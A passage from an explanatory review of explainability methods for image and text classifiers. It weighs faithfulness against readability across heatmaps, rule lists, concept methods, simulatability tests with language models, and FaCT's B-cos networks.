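For sparrows, alpha was 0.70, so the experts disagreed 30 per cent as much as they would have by chance. For blackbirds it was 0.18, close to what random ranking would give. Alpha for all 64 items was 0.44, which is low agreement by the researchers' standard because it is below 0.67. Each of the four explanations for a bird seems to count as a separate item, so the experts probably saw only 16 sets.

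The preference for the combination is plausible, since it contains everything in the other two CoReX explanations, and the heatmap can show which part of the bird the rule refers to. But the experts also ranked the official descriptions highly, and those contain no information about the network, so the experts were not judging how well an explanation described it. To find out whether the combination helps people understand the network, researchers would have to ask people to predict its labels.

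### Models in place of people

Testing a new explanation method normally requires a new group of participants, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict PASTA's ratings. The program uses CLIP to convert either the photograph with the heatmap on top or a sentence listing the concepts into a list of numbers. A single layer of weights then turns these numbers into a predicted star rating.

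The researchers compared the predictions with the annotators' most common rating, using quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. On whether an explanation matches the annotator's own reasoning, the program scored 0.55 and a randomly chosen annotator scored 0.73. The annotator had some advantage, because their own rating helped determine the most common one. The program's score fell to 0.51 for explanation methods not used in its training and to 0.48 for new photographs.

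The program could help researchers cheaply estimate whether people would find an explanation convincing. But it has no access to the classifier, so it can't distinguish a faithful heatmap from a plausible but unfaithful one. Developers who adjusted their methods to raise this score would be optimising for plausibility.

Another approach is to give the simulatability test to a language model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* for text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The language model, called the simulator, receives a task description, some examples with the classifier's labels, and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts.

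The classifier had mislabelled half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But even without any examples or explanations, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). These simulators had no information about the classifier, so they presumably made the same mistakes because the same texts were misleading for both.

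For three of the four simulators, explanations raised the scores only slightly, whether they highlighted words, listed concepts or gave reasons in sentences. The fourth showed the opposite pattern. The quality of the explanations made little difference, as two methods had the same average score of 0.712 despite giving very different explanations. When the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept that supported "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other's main concept for that class was about professors and scholarship and counted against the label.

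Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. Explicitly instructing them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. The suspicion also fits the finding that explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This finding doesn't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little that was new to them.

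Hiding the class names makes it harder for a simulator to classify the texts directly. If the labels are "Class 0" and "Class 1", it has to learn what each one means from the examples and explanations. But explanations can then score better by revealing the hidden names. The researchers showed this with a sham explanation containing only the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real concept method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its label.

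People can take the same shortcut of judging a picture themselves and assuming that the classifier will agree. In the experiment with cats and horses, participants expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right 42.9 per cent of the time. A comparison group without explanations shows how well people can predict the classifier using this shortcut, and automated tests need one too. Poché and colleagues also recommend testing on more images that the classifier gets wrong, using several different simulators, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and including a sham explanation to check for leaked labels.

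Their results may not apply to image classifiers, which they did not test. The simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step before answering. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at classifying the pictures without one.

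## What is lost when an explanation is made easier to read

A printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but nobody can use it, which suggests that an explanation can become readable only by becoming less faithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses this to argue against post-hoc explanation in general. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary.

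Rudin adds that a surrogate with 90 per cent agreement is wrong a tenth of the time. Users who can't tell when it is wrong have no reason ever to trust it. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, because a surrogate can produce the same labels from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, saw that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may use only those. ProPublica's model may therefore have named a feature that COMPAS doesn't use, which is the opposite of the problem with Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules, which hid features that a classifier used.

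A short explanation has to leave something out, but what remains can still be true. "Covering the spout changes this picture's label" describes almost nothing of the classifier, yet a program can check it. Some philosophers also defend explanations that are strictly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares them to idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in scientific models, such as a surface without friction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that people can understand a model adequately through an explanation that has imperfect fidelity and computes its answers differently from the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where and how the explanation departs from the model.

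That condition is hard to meet. A physicist knows that real surfaces have friction and can estimate the error, but someone looking at a LIME heatmap usually can't. The condition is easier to meet with a surrogate, because a program can run the surrogate and the classifier on the same picture and withhold the explanation if their labels differ. This deals with Rudin's unknown tenth but doesn't help with COMPAS, where the labels could match every time. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes the middle position that post-hoc explanations can give people some grasp of the connections within a model, including merely probabilistic ones, but not an understanding of why the model behaves as it does.

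### Cutting a rule list from eight rules to two

An invented example shows what can be lost when a list of rules is shortened. A network has labelled 1,000 pictures "teapot" or "vase", and a program has extracted eight rules. The program checks them in order and uses the first that applies. The first seven rules all give the label "teapot", which matches the network's label for all 500 pictures they cover. The eighth, "otherwise vase", covers the other 500, of which the network labelled 480 "vase" and 20 "teapot".

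The last column gives the agreement fidelity of a list that stops at that row and then ends with "otherwise vase":

| Rule | "Teapot" if there is | Pictures covered | Total rules in the list | Agreement fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a spout and a handle | 400 | 2 | 0.880 |
| 2 | a spout and a lid | 40 | 3 | 0.920 |
| 3 | a handle and a lid | 25 | 4 | 0.945 |
| 4 | a spout and a saucer | 15 | 5 | 0.960 |
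| 5 | a lid and a cup | 10 | 6 | 0.970 |
| 6 | steam | 6 | 7 | 0.976 |
| 7 | a shop's watermark | 4 | 8 | 0.980 |

Cutting the list from eight rules to four lowers agreement fidelity by only 0.035, and cutting it to two lowers it by another 0.065. Removing the watermark rule, the one a developer would most want to see, lowers it by just 0.004. Agreement fidelity is calculated by counting pictures, so a program that uses it to shorten a list will drop the rules for rare shortcuts first. NeSyFOLD's rule learner sets a minimum number of pictures per rule, which has the same effect.

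All the disagreements with the network come from the rule "otherwise vase", which is wrong for 20 of the 500 pictures it covers in the full list and 120 of the 600 it covers in the shortest one. If the shortest list ended with "otherwise no explanation" instead, it would match the network on all 400 pictures it covered and leave the other 600 unexplained. Shortening the list would then reduce coverage rather than accuracy, at least in matching the network's labels.

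A shorter list can also help readers predict the network's label more accurately. Suppose they apply the two-rule list perfectly but misapply the eight-rule list to 15 per cent of pictures. If those mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the rules, readers will predict the label correctly for 88 per cent of pictures with the short list and about 84 per cent with the long one (0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.836).

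### Where heatmaps and rules lose information

Heatmaps become easier to read mainly through smoothing. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain in a plain gradient heatmap isn't just noise. Many networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such networks can change their output abruptly and sometimes rely on single pixels, so smoothing removes something real. The researchers measure graininess as

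EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's variation at spatial frequency ω. EF, the expected frequency, is high for fine speckle and low for broad blobs. They then estimate the loss of faithfulness as

gap = |EF of the plain gradient − EF of the heatmap|

For a small convolutional network, EF (multiplied by 10,000) was 0.390 for the plain gradient, 0.286 for SmoothGrad and 0.293 for Grad-CAM. The gap from the plain gradient was 0.104 for SmoothGrad and 0.097 for Grad-CAM, but only 0.007 for integrated gradients. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had by far the largest gap, at 0.130.

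These figures measure how much each method smooths, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even though it can miss saturated evidence entirely. EF also ignores position, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. A heatmap with every highlight shifted to the wrong place could therefore also have a gap of zero.

Grad-CAM loses further detail because of its coarse grid. Rule sets lose information through thresholds, limits on length and one-word filter names. Agreement fidelity falls if a threshold or a missing rule changes a label, but a bad name doesn't affect it, because renaming a filter changes no labels. Keeping more detail doesn't guarantee faithfulness. NeSyFOLD's long rule set for ten indoor scenes matches fewer than half of the network's labels.

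Fluent sentences are even easier to read, but they can more easily misrepresent the classifier's reasons. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers that take both a picture and text, such as detectors of offensive memes. They fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on explanations written by people, because no record of a classifier's true reasons exists. Fine-tuning alone produced explanations with poor faithfulness. Results improved when they also gave GPT-2 the classifier's internal representation and added training terms that tied the text to the classifier's behaviour.

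### Training a network to produce better-looking heatmaps

Developers can also make heatmaps more convincing by changing the network. In explanation-guided training, they mark the object in each training picture and add a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between heatmap and marked object

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the hope that a network whose heatmaps fall on the object will also rely on the object. They used small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training pictures. In the main test the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

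Two of the training terms acted directly on the heatmap. One penalised scores outside the garment, and the other pulled the heatmap towards the garment's outline. They raised the share of the heatmap that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Another term did not act on the heatmap, but trained the network on pictures that showed only the garment. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in the heatmaps.

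To check what the networks relied on, the researchers compared accuracy on pictures with only the garment and pictures with only the shortcut. Training on garments alone most reliably shifted the networks towards using the garment, especially for coloured squares and strong background shortcuts. It helped less with colour casts, which remain on the garment after the background is removed. The two heatmap terms had smaller and less consistent effects.

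How much the heatmaps improved also depended on the method used to make them. The improvement was clearest for the plain gradient, which the researchers had used in training, and for closely related methods. Heatmaps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less. These three methods run the network on altered pictures, so their heatmaps should also have shifted to the garment if the network had really switched to relying on it.

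In one experiment, faithfulness scores fell even though the heatmaps looked better and the network behaved better. Dembinsky and colleagues applied all the training terms together to a ResNet-18 trained on images with coloured squares that matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The network became more accurate when the squares were random and relied more on the garment, and its heatmaps shifted towards the garment too. Yet scores on a pixel-removal test fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps had shifted further towards the garment than the network's actual reliance had. Heatmaps of the original network could score very well by highlighting the square.

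The shortcuts were artificial, and overlap with a marked object measures plausibility, not readability. But when people use heatmaps to check a classifier, a heatmap that falls on the object is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the object if someone trained the network to produce such heatmaps.

### Two cases where both seemed to improve

ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, is supposed to improve faithfulness and readability together. A language model proposes visible features for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation program finds them in pictures. ConEx then learns a direction in the classifier's activations for each feature and makes a heatmap for each. The final heatmap adds these up, with the weight

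w = (p − p without the concept) / p

where p is the probability of the class. If blackening the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak gets a weight of 0.75.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx had an insertion area of 59.1 per cent and a deletion area of 8.5 per cent. The next best method, iterated integrated attributions, had 58.0 and 9.5. The lead is small, and ConEx has an advantage because its weight w is itself a short deletion test, so the method partly builds in what is being measured. Elisha and colleagues found similar results with other replacement values, but changing those values doesn't remove the advantage.

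They also compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that find concepts automatically. In a study with 58 people, participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and looked for the same concept among five candidates. They could choose up to three. The first two rows below come from tests that add or remove whole concepts, and the last two from the participants:

| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
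|---|---|---|---|
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 44.9 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 10.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |

ConEx did best on every measure. MCD beat ACE on both faithfulness tests, but participants matched MCD's concepts correctly much less often than ACE's. They judged more of MCD's concepts recognisable, though that difference was not statistically significant. So even in this study, the more faithful of two methods could be the harder one to use. Participants only had to recognise concepts and were not asked to predict the classifier's labels.

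ConEx keeps a concept only if it appears in enough pictures of its class and if the class's concepts cover enough of the object. The usual limits leave either 3,602 or 4,602 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes (the paper gives both numbers). Stricter limits left 1,022, or about one per class, and reduced faithfulness, measured by insertion area, to 57.4. Looser limits left 5,835 and reduced it further, to 56.8, which Elisha and colleagues attribute to noisy concepts. They didn't test whether people found the shorter list easier to use.

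The ConEx paper counts it as a strength that the method leaves out spurious correlations, but this is a strength only if the classifier doesn't rely on them. Like LAD, ConEx starts from a language model's list of features, so it could miss a shortcut such as the copyright tag on the horse images.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report improvements from pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. They pruned in stages a ResNet-18 for ten ImageNet classes, resetting and retraining the remaining weights each time. Accuracy was 84.2 per cent before pruning and 84.0 per cent after 70 per cent of the weights were removed.

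Light pruning concentrated the heatmaps on fewer pixels. It also improved the plain gradient's score on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, and the score was best at 20 per cent pruning. The researchers conclude that moderate pruning makes heatmaps more focused and more faithful.

Their results for integrated gradients fit this conclusion less well. Its ROAD score hardly changed up to 20 per cent pruning and was highest at 50 to 70 per cent, where the researchers saw background noise return to the heatmaps. Heavy pruning also made concepts harder to read. When the researchers used CRAFT to extract concepts for the class "parachute", the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water or unrelated textures from 30 per cent pruning onwards, and at 70 per cent most were mixed or irrelevant. This evidence is thin, since the researchers judged one class by eye and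 ran no tests with other people. A steeper ROAD curve may also mean that a pruned network is more fragile, whichever pixels are removed. Comparing the curve with one for random pixel removal in the same network would help to show whether fragility explains the steeper slope.

### Could these measures have revealed a conflict?

Suwal and colleagues measure readability with the Gini index, which rises from 0 towards 1 as fewer pixels share the total score. ROAD, like the deletion test, uses only the order of the pixels. Suppose a heatmap gives four regions the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, and someone squares them:

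| Heatmap | Scores | Gini index | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | first to fourth |
| Squared | 16, 9, 4, 1 | 0.42 | first to fourth |

The squared heatmap looks more focused, so it scores higher on readability, and its faithfulness score is exactly the same. But if the original numbers were Shapley values, the first region contributed four times as much as the last, and the squared heatmap makes it look like sixteen times. Neither score reflects this exaggeration.

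The gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues measure has the opposite bias. It grows whenever a heatmap becomes smoother than the plain gradient, so it will register a conflict between smoothness and faithfulness even if the classifier never used the fine detail that smoothing removes.

A better test would use one classifier and several versions of the same explanation, such as the rule list at different lengths. Each person would study one version and then predict the classifier's labels for new pictures, including edited ones and ones the classifier gets wrong. A program would also apply each version to the same pictures to predict the labels. If a shorter version made the program's predictions less accurate but people's predictions more accurate, that would be direct evidence of a trade-off.

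### Changing the classifier instead

Pruning and explanation-guided training both produce a new network. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a new network, using a smooth version of ReLU. The plain gradient's EF fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and its heatmap became much smoother. The heatmap was still the exact gradient of that network because it was not processed afterwards.

The same logic applies to replacing a network's final layers with rules, as NeSyFOLD does. Because the rules assign the label, they describe exactly how the new classifier combines its features, and their agreement fidelity is 1 by construction. However, they only approximate the old classifier and do not explain the layers below them.

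Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, try to make the account exact all the way down to the pixels. They start with a B-cos network, whose units compute

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here x is the unit's input, w is its weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. The constant B sets how strongly the unit suppresses inputs that don't line up with its weights. For any given picture, the cosine is a fixed number, so each unit, and therefore the whole network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

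FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active concepts out of many thousands. If F stands for the original activations, F′ for the rebuilt ones and g for the remaining layers, the two class scores are

old score = g(F)

new score = g(F′)

The remaining layers receive only F′, so the new score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". The sum only approximates the old score, because F′ is an approximation of F.

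Contributions that add up exactly to the output also don't show what the output would be without a concept. For example, suppose a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 receives the input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, and the second input contributes 0. But setting the second input to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. In practice, FaCT's contributions seem to be a good guide to the effect of removing a concept. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score faster than using the other importance measures tested.

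On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She bases this mainly on data in tables with meaningful columns, but also argues that some readability can be built into image classifiers without losing accuracy. FaCT's loss is small, but it doesn't include any difference in accuracy between B-cos networks and ordinary ones.

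Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The volunteers saw each concept as the ten images that activated it most. They rated FaCT's concepts clearly higher than single channels of a B-cos network, but the researchers show the average ratings only in a chart. The researchers also report that adding heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points. That comparison appears to cover only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. These would probably have scored somewhat higher in a second round even without heatmaps, because some of the low ratings were due to chance.

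Some of FaCT's concepts remained unreadable to the volunteers. A few others are active in every picture, and deleting them from an early layer makes accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent an average picture, which the autoencoder needs to rebuild the activations. An exact explanation has to include them, even though they don't help a reader understand why the network classified a particular picture as a school bus. The researchers leave open whether a network without unreadable concepts could be as accurate.
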